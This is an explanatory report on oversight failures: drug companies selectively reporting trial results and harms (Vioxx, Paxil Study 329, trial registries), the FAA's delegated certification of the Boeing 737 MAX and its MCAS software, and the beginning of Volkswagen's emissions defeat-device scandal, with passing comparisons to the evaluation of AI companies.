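Companies reported 47 percent of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials as unsuccessful, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The 11 percent comes from a slightly different count of the older trials, four out of 37 instead of three out of 36.) The exaggeration of the effect size fell by about half, from 0.10 to 0.05. As a share of the true effect, it fell less, from about a third to about a fifth, because the newer drugs were also less effective.

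Two of the four newer drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone, accounted for all the missing and misreported trials in that group. Journals published vilazodone's two successful trials and none of its five failed ones, so its effect size was 0.28 in print and 0.16 in the FDA's files. An article on desvenlafaxine combined two failed trials and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant result. When Turner and colleagues combined the same trials using the results in the FDA's files, the benefit was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Journals published every trial of the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, with the result the FDA had found.

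The exaggeration in the newer record disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in the trials, so this analysis excludes many of the failures that a company might want to hide.

The samples are small and include only pre-approval trials of drugs that the FDA approved. Trials of the same drug are also not fully independent, since one company may decide how to report them all. The researchers could not extend the series past 2013 because the FDA had approved no later drug for use on its own against ordinary major depression. A company's record of reporting antidepressant trials may differ from its record on drugs that work more reliably, because it would have fewer failures to hide with those drugs.

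### How much journals leave out about harms

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a trial patient during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished sources, such as company reports and trial registries. Some of these studies matched the published and unpublished versions of the same trials. Among those, a median of 95 percent of the unpublished versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 46 percent of the published ones.

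In eleven studies that counted adverse events, someone who relied on the published articles would have missed between 43 and 100 percent of them, with a median of 64 percent. Golder and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may overstate the usual gap, because researchers who find a large gap are more likely to get their results published.

Leaving out events does not necessarily make a drug look safer than the treatment it is compared with. Golder and colleagues also examined 20 pooled analyses of harms, with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the estimates more precise, but in most cases made little difference to the direction of the risk or its statistical significance. If, in a hypothetical trial with equal groups, 40 patients on a drug and 20 on placebo had headaches, but the article mentions only 20 and 10, the drug still seems to double the risk. Readers will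 think headaches are half as common as they are, and will find it harder to rule out chance, but will not think the drug prevents them. Omission is more misleading when more events are left out for one group than for the other, or when the harm is rare and serious, because a few cases can then determine whether the drug appears to cause it.

Some omission is unavoidable in a short article. Hodkinson, Gamble and Tudur Smith (2016), in *Reporting of harms outcomes*, compared articles on five trials of Roche's weight-loss drug orlistat with the company's full reports. The reports averaged 163,411 words and the articles 7,265. The articles devoted a larger share of their words to safety, about 10 percent compared with 3 percent in the reports. But in three of the trials, the article named no more than one in 20 of the kinds of adverse event recorded, and the articles did not indicate that they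 included only a selection. Hodkinson and colleagues describe all the missing kinds of event as mild to moderate and unrelated to the drug, though the articles also omitted some serious events.

Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out serious adverse events, which are those that kill or endanger the patient, require a hospital stay, or cause lasting disability or a birth defect. In *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015) randomly sampled 300 late-stage trials with at least one such event listed in the American trial registry, then looked for the matching articles.

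The researchers found no article for 78 of the 300 trials, and for another 20 the article covered a different period or different groups of patients. Of the remaining 202 articles, 26 did not mention serious adverse events and four reported none, though the registry listed more than 100 events for six of those 30 trials. Another 33 articles did not give full totals for each treatment group. Of the 139 that did, 44 gave numbers that differed from the registry's. The registry's number was higher in 31 of these, often by 30 percent or more. Only 33 of the 300 trials had an article that gave matching numbers and described all the kinds of event.

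Tang and colleagues note that they do not know which source was right when the two disagreed. Industry was the main funder of 264 of the trials, and 27 of those (10 percent) had a fully adequate article, compared with 6 of the other 36 (17 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference, so the study does not show that companies were worse than other funders. Poor reporting of harms may be common across medical journals, a practice that companies benefit from but did not create.

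### The heart attacks missing from the Vioxx article

In November 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR, a trial sponsored by the drug company Merck. It compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in more than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial mainly tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and it was. The researchers also monitored heart attacks.

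Five years later, the journal's editors reported that three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx, were missing from the data they had received. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) gives the numbers with and without those heart attacks.

| | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, three omitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
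| All patients, three included | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, three omitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, three included | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The three cases alone made little difference. Even without them, patients on Vioxx had more than four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. But the article gave percentages instead of counts, and it presented the difference as naproxen reducing the risk, the explanation more favorable to Vioxx. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them.

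The missing cases mattered more for a second claim, that the risk depended on whether patients had a medical reason to take aspirin. All three were in patients without such a reason, by far the larger group. Including them raised that group's relative risk to 3.00, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78. The data could not quite rule out chance, but they were very poor grounds for reassuring most patients.

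Merck (2005) replied that the article had accurately described the results as of a preset cutoff date, and that the company had disclosed the data promptly. A fixed cutoff is normally a good safeguard, since it stops researchers from ending the count at a convenient moment. But a subpoenaed memo showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks by July 2000, more than four months before publication. They could have kept the planned analysis and added a sentence reporting the heart attacks. Curfman and colleagues also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

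Merck had given the FDA the three cases in August 2000, before the article came out, and the FDA made them public the following February. The journal's editors learned of them then, but assumed that they had occurred too late for the article. The editors did not publish their concerns until December 2005, five years after the article. By then, Merck had withdrawn Vioxx because of evidence that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

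### The reanalysis of Study 329

Some events in the VIGOR trial were missing from the article. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, some of the most worrying events were reported under a milder name.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored Study 329, which assigned 275 depressed adolescents to paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks (Psychiatric News, *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*). The 2001 article reporting the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for them. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues obtained the trial's data and reanalyzed it according to the original plan. They found that paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol (MDedge, *paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression*). The original claim that it worked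 had rested on four outcomes that were not in the protocol (Fraguas, 2016, *Reanálisis del estudio 329*).

To check the harms, the team needed more than summary tables, so they obtained the original case report forms for 34 percent of the patients, or about 93 people. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that after reading these forms, the team reclassified some events from "mood lability", the original researchers' term, to suicidal thoughts or behavior. A reader might have doubted the efficacy claim by comparing the article with the protocol, but could only have questioned the safety claim by reading individual patients' records.

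In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it. The government also alleged that the company had helped prepare a misleading article about Study 329. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, after a lawyer sued the journal's owner (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, some approvingly. A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, and the journal's review was still open in April 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

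### What registration changed

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2005, when the leading medical journals' registration rule took effect, the registration rate rose by 73 percent in five months. AI developers have no comparable registry for their tests.

A 2007 law also required researchers to post the results of many trials on the registry within a year of completion, even if no journal published them. They must give figures for every primary and secondary outcome and, since September 2009, list all serious adverse events by treatment group. The government can fine researchers who do not comply up to $10,000 a day and withhold grants from those with federal funding.

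The public can now find many trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov that journals leave out. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) examined 594 trials with posted results and found no journal article for half of them, although some articles may have appeared later. Among trials with both, 99 percent of registry entries gave the number of serious adverse events in each group, compared with 63 percent of articles. Researchers must fill in a standard form for the registry, but they can choose what to mention in a journal article.

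The newer antidepressant trials listed in Turner's 2022 paper also suggest that registration helped. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form, while six of the eight without one were not. This is weak evidence, because the unregistered trials were probably older and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug, but it fits Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect was close to zero in preregistered trials. Turner and his coauthors think the new rules played a major part, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved the reporting of antidepressant trials anyway.

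Enforcement has been weak. Tang and colleagues described compliance with the 2007 law as low in 2015. Turner and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected. At $10,000 a day, that equals about half a million days of overdue results across all the late trials. Many journals that officially require registration also continued to publish trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

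Even full compliance would not force an article to agree with the registry or the FDA. In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that an article had again contradicted the FDA, this time on Auvelity, a recently approved antidepressant. He says the FDA judged one of the drug's main trials negative, but the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published it as clearly positive. He needed more than 200 hours with FDA documents, trial records and legal filings to make his case, and few doctors have that much time for one drug. FDA findings can also lead to a formal correction. In June 2026, after such findings, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its article on the main trial of Tavneos, a drug sold by Amgen (The Jerusalem Post, *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*).

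Registries are also no more reliable than the summaries researchers post on them. If a company's staff record a suicide attempt as a mood change, the registry will list a mood change. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* that reporting of harms in trials of antidepressants for adolescents remains incomplete.

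Turner and his coauthors favor a more basic change, called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides, before anyone knows the results, whether to publish the study. A failed trial then has the same chance of acceptance as a successful one, and reviewers already know which outcome was meant to be the main one. By late 2021 more than 300 journals in various fields offered this option, but few major medical journals did.

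## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Researchers could catch drug companies leaving out results because the FDA held a fuller record. The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), depends more on the companies it regulates. It must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but under an arrangement called delegated certification, it lets manufacturers' employees decide whether much of the design meets its rules.

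In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner from 1967. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, new software had pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Before the first crash, most MAX pilots did not know the software existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how the FAA approved this software. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

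### How a company's employees do the regulator's work

A manufacturer that wants approval for a design submits certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules. It then does the tests and analyses. Next, someone must examine the evidence and find that the design complies. This is sometimes an FAA engineer, but often an authorized representative, a Boeing employee permitted to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Finally, the FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. For a new version of an old aircraft, such as the MAX, it amends the existing certificate.

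The FAA has delegated work this way for more than 50 years because it has too few staff to check everything and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than outsiders do. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. In principle, the FAA delegates the checking of well-understood or low-risk designs, and its own engineers check anything new or critical to safety.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and a contact at the agency supervised each one's work. In 2005 the FAA created a program that authorizes a whole company instead. Boeing then appointed and managed its own representatives, about 1,500 of them, with little involvement from the FAA. Boeing managers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the engineers had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under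 both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

Representatives are supposed to serve the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them. The embedded assessors at AI companies at least work for outside organizations. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's approval at the FAA's request found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program and that some of them were new to the work.

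### How much of the MAX Boeing certified

In 2013 the FAA let Boeing handle 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32 percent). By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing was handling 79 of 91 (87 percent). These counts come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA.

These figures don't support the claim, often made by critics, that Boeing certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts. The highest figure for the MAX is 87 percent, which is a share of tasks. One task may cover an entire system, such as the autopilot, so nobody can convert that figure into a share of parts. The inspector general reported that four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX. The 96 percent claim may have begun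 as a company-wide figure of this kind.

A high share of delegated work is not strong evidence of danger. Manufacturers certified many other aircraft under similar arrangements, and American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Which tasks the FAA delegates matters more. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the 87 percent included the plans that covered the software involved in the crashes.

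### What the software did

Boeing started the MAX, a 737 with larger engines, in 2011 because Airbus was already taking orders for a more fuel-efficient rival. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go higher and further forward on the wings, which changed how the plane flew. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust could pitch the nose up further. If the angle becomes too high, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. In one required FAA test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules call for a smooth response.

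Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, they turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off during an ordinary climb.

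The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. It could also activate repeatedly, and on the flight that crashed in Indonesia it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to pull it back up.

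Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once each time it activated, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The House committee found that after strengthening MCAS on the MAX, Boeing did not analyze what would happen if one or more components failed. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved the change, but later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

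### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, but the FAA's engineers did not get a clear picture of what the system could do. Boeing's lawyers wrote to the House committee that employees had mentioned the system to the FAA by name many times and had called it new. The committee's staff accepted that some employees had done so.

In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group therefore planned to keep using the name inside Boeing but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The description was technically accurate, so this is a case of selective reporting as much as of conflicted judgment.

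Boeing had a strong financial reason to want pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required that training, and Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more. The requirement could therefore have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million, depending on how many of the optional planes Southwest bought.

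On the day in March 2016 when managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA asking to remove references to MCAS from the flight manual and training materials. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger version. The committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner did.

Courthouse News, citing the inspector general's timeline, reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane had not. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that it had told the FAA. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes.

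The FAA's engineers might still have noticed the problem if the agency had kept responsibility for approving the safety analyses that covered MCAS. In 2015 the FAA decided to retain approval of one of these analyses, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's draft and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected another analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the plane in March 2017.

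The international panel thought that engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, a document that examines an unusual feature of a design. It also thought the paper would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically about MCAS.

### Four seconds or ten

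FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds if a system like MCAS activates when it shouldn't. In November 2012 Boeing tested this in a simulator, and one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic" because by then the plane was flying too fast for him to slow it down.

One slow response does not prove the assumption wrong, and Boeing's internal documents put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. But a safety analysis also has to cover slower pilots, and a test pilot in a simulator is probably better prepared than an airline crew facing several alarms at once. The test also took place more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger. Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, so its engineers had not forgotten it. The company told the committee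 that it had no record of sharing these documents with the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

A crew could survive the failure, as one did on the same plane the day before the crash in Indonesia. The plane had the same sensor fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was going wrong and told the other two to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

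Boeing continued to influence the evidence on pilots' reaction times after the crashes. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests.

### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Several authorized representatives knew about problems or asked good questions while Boeing was developing and selling the MAX. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

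| What a representative knew or asked | When | What happened at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system | 2013 | The representative agreed |
| Could one faulty sensor set off MCAS? | 2015, 2016 | Colleagues discounted the concern |
| Could pilots cope if MCAS kept activating? | 2016 | Boeing found no violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
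| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | 2015–2018 | At least four representatives knew of the result |
| An alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes | 2017 | A representative agreed to wait until 2020 for the repair |

In most of these cases the representatives had no duty to tell the FAA. Their job was to decide whether a design met particular requirements, and a representative could honestly find that it did without passing on other worries about the plane. The faulty alert was an exception because Boeing had made it part of the approved design, so every plane had to have a working one, even though the FAA's rules did not otherwise require it. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 MAX planes on which the alert did not work, more than 80 percent of the fleet.

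Colleagues' answers to representatives may well have been sincere. When one representative asked in 2016 what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This was wrong, but nothing suggests that the colleague was lying. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem, he or she was told that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This happened in both crashes.

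In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the results from a whistleblower. People who felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, and the survey cannot show that anyone approved something they should have rejected. Still, an aircraft needs findings from many people. If ten representatives each had an independent 39 percent chance of feeling pressure, the chance that at least one of them did would be:

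1 − 0.61¹⁰ = 0.993, or about 99 percent

The FAA's own managers did not always resist Boeing either. Rules require manufacturers to minimize the danger from an engine that breaks apart in flight, and FAA specialists believed that fragments could cut the MAX's rudder cable. FAA managers accepted Boeing's design even though at least 18 of the agency's officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against it. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing refused to let the company remove some lightning protection from the wings of its 787 airliner. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Managers are entitled to overrule their experts, and neither issue played a part in the MAX crashes. But these cases suggest that moving a decision from Boeing back to the FAA would not be enough to make it independent of the company.

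### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the crash in Indonesia, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines that did not mention MCAS. Boeing sent the airlines a description of the system three days later. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

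The decision was less reckless than it sounds, because the estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flying by a fleet of thousands of planes. Only a few hundred were flying at the time, so the estimate implied a fairly small chance of a crash in the months before a fix. But the reliability of that short-term figure depended on assumptions about sensors and pilots, and the crash in Indonesia had just cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions. The public could not weigh the risk because it learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

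### Concealment or a bad process

The House committee's staff concluded that Boeing had a "culture of concealment". The Department of Transportation OIG put more emphasis on the certification process. Its 2021 audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX, but that this process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The year before, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation panel had similarly said that the FAA followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing needed to reconsider (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing*, 2020).

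The two accounts disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. The inspector general also recorded that Boeing had failed to submit documents, and the House committee's staff admitted that many of the omissions broke no rule. The staff found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone about MCAS or had shown poor judgment. Their best evidence of intent is the 2013 minutes, which give avoiding scrutiny as a reason for the wording, but no senior Boeing official attended that meeting.

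The criminal case supports a narrower claim of concealment. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person charged.

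In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The two sides made a new deal in 2025, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed with the government that this served the public interest. Boeing has admitted to deceiving its regulator, but no court has convicted the company or anyone who worked for it.

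Concealment best explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS, since Boeing had a motive to keep it out of the manuals and asked the FAA to remove it from them. The weak process better explains how a dangerous design passed certification. Many of the people who let it through seem to have believed it was safe, including the engineer who thought MCAS would shut down and the chief engineer who did not know how many sensors it used. The threat of prosecution would not have changed their minds, but an FAA engineer with the full safety analysis and enough time to read it might have.

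### The reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, describes several of its requirements. The FAA must approve each representative individually and assign safety advisers who communicate with them directly, which restores part of the older system. The agency may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The law also extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees, contractors and suppliers.

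Another section of the law addresses the gap that had let Boeing withhold its doubts. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, operates safety-critical functions without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. Its Boeing office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers, about as many as before, and was still investigating undue pressure on representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized the management of its representatives, but managers could still retaliate against them, for example when setting their pay.

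The Department of Transportation's inspector general wrote in an audit that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*). The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing designs, under which the FAA had judged parts of the MAX by older standards.

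### Approving a design and approving an airplane

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX a few minutes after takeoff. Everyone survived. Investigators found that four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could make a repair nearby, and nobody had recorded this or put the bolts back.

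This failure differed from MCAS because the Alaska Airlines plane did not match its approved design, whereas the planes that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had the software that the FAA had approved. A type certificate approves a design, and if the design is dangerous, every plane built to it is dangerous, even if the factory makes no mistakes. An airworthiness certificate, the last step in production, confirms that a single plane is safe to operate.

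Taking authority away from Boeing did not prevent the second kind of failure. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the FAA itself was responsible for the final certificate of the Alaska Airlines plane, which Boeing delivered in October 2023. The FAA did not notice that bolts were missing behind a finished wall, where an inspector at the end of the production line cannot easily see.

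The FAA has since returned this authority to Boeing. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the right to issue them for all planes of both types. The FAA (2026) reported finding comparable production quality over eight months, whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It said it would continue its own inspections and audits, and its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production.

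Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment because, like Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different funders, it kept the product much the same and changed who judged it. It would have been more convincing if the FAA's announcement had included figures. Boeing's employees may also have known whose week it was, and they knew their authority depended on the result, so they had good reason to be careful during the trial. Even if Boeing's and the FAA's findings matched perfectly, both could have missed the same defects.

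The result also applies only to certificates for individual planes, so it does not show that Boeing's representatives can judge a new design independently. The FAA describes them as an "independent group within the company", and in May 2025 it renewed for three years Boeing's overall authority to do certification work. But in 2021 the inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's program did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. Comparing inspections of finished planes cannot settle that disagreement. A better test would have FAA engineers review a sample of the representatives' design decisions without knowing their conclusions.

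## Volkswagen and cars that behaved differently under test

Boeing's representatives had to judge whether a design met the rules. A car emissions test requires less judgment, because instruments measure whether the exhaust is above or below the legal limit. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test in the United States for years without anyone having to alter a reading, because their emissions were below the limit during the test. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

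### A test that every carmaker knows in advance

During an emissions test, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a drive cycle, which sets the car's speed for every second of the test, while instruments measure the tailpipe emissions. The laboratory divides the total emissions by the distance the wheels have covered and compares the result with the limit. For the newer European diesels discussed below, the limit is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer.

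A fixed cycle makes results comparable because no car's result depends on how hilly its route was. But regulators have to publish the cycle so that carmakers can design for it, which also lets them program a car's engine computer to detect it.

To sell a car in the United States, a carmaker applies to the EPA for a certificate for each model year. The California Air Resources Board issues its own. The application includes the maker's test results and a description of every part or program that changes how the emission controls work, with a reason for each. Some changes are legitimate, because an engine may need different settings to start in the cold or to avoid damage.

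A defeat device is a part or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the conditions of the official test. American law prohibits devices that weaken the controls in normal driving conditions, unless the official test substantially covers those conditions, the device protects the car against damage or accident, or the engine needs it to start. The EPA will not certify a car with a prohibited device, but it learns what software a car contains mainly from the maker's application.

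### How the software recognized the test

Volkswagen admitted how its scheme worked in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. Their supervisors realized they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough customers. The engineers therefore adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, that could distinguish a test from ordinary driving.

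The software checked whether the car was following one of the regulators' standard test cycles. Citing the EPA, *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* by Meyer, Bernard and colleagues (2023) lists the signs the software used: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Suppose, to simplify, that a cycle begins with the car idling for 20 seconds, reaching 50 kilometers an hour by the end of the first minute, and stopping after two minutes. A commuter might match the first minute by accident, but hardly anyone would match ten minutes of the cycle, especially without turning the steering wheel.

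If the driving matched, the car ran in what engineers called "dyno mode" and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with much weaker emission controls. Larger cars with an Audi engine cleaned their exhaust differently, by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. On the road, the software injected less of it, so the car could have a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the trunk, and go longer between services. The defeat device therefore made the cars more convenient for buyers, who had no reason to complain about it, but it harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust.

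Some engineers objected. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that Audi's software was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and that they absolutely could not use it in that form. That fall, others took their concerns to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. As at Boeing, people inside the company had noticed the problem, but at Volkswagen a manager chose to deceive the regulator.

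In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then reversed the logic, so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they also activated a feature that checked whether the steering wheel was turning. Volkswagen installed the updated software when cars already on the road came in for maintenance, and in 2014 it told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

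### Three diesels on Californian roads

The people who exposed the fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organization, knew that diesels in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to show European legislators that carmakers could do better, and expected to prove this by testing diesels built for the stricter American limits. In November 2012 it invited bids to run the tests.

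A research center at West Virginia University won the contract. In *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, Arvind Thiruvengadam, who carried out the road tests, puts the award at about $69,000. In the spring of 2013 his team drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on highways, through the centers of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up and down a mountain road. Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which WVU Today, the university's news service, describes as the size of a couple of shoe boxes, plus a small generator or battery pack. The center had developed an early version in the late 1990s to test trucks.

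On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and the Passat 5 to 20 times as much. But both cars passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers as part of the same project. The BMW's emissions were low on the road, which helped to rule out the innocent explanations that the instrument was reading too high or that no diesel could stay clean in real traffic.

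Thiruvengadam stresses that his team did not find a defeat device and that nobody could have identified one from three cars. The team had scanned the cars' computers and found no sign of a fault, but the gap might still have come from a legitimate design that performed badly on hills or in heavy traffic. Someone had to question Volkswagen to find out whether the cause was the design or a defeat device.

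### Sixteen months of explanations

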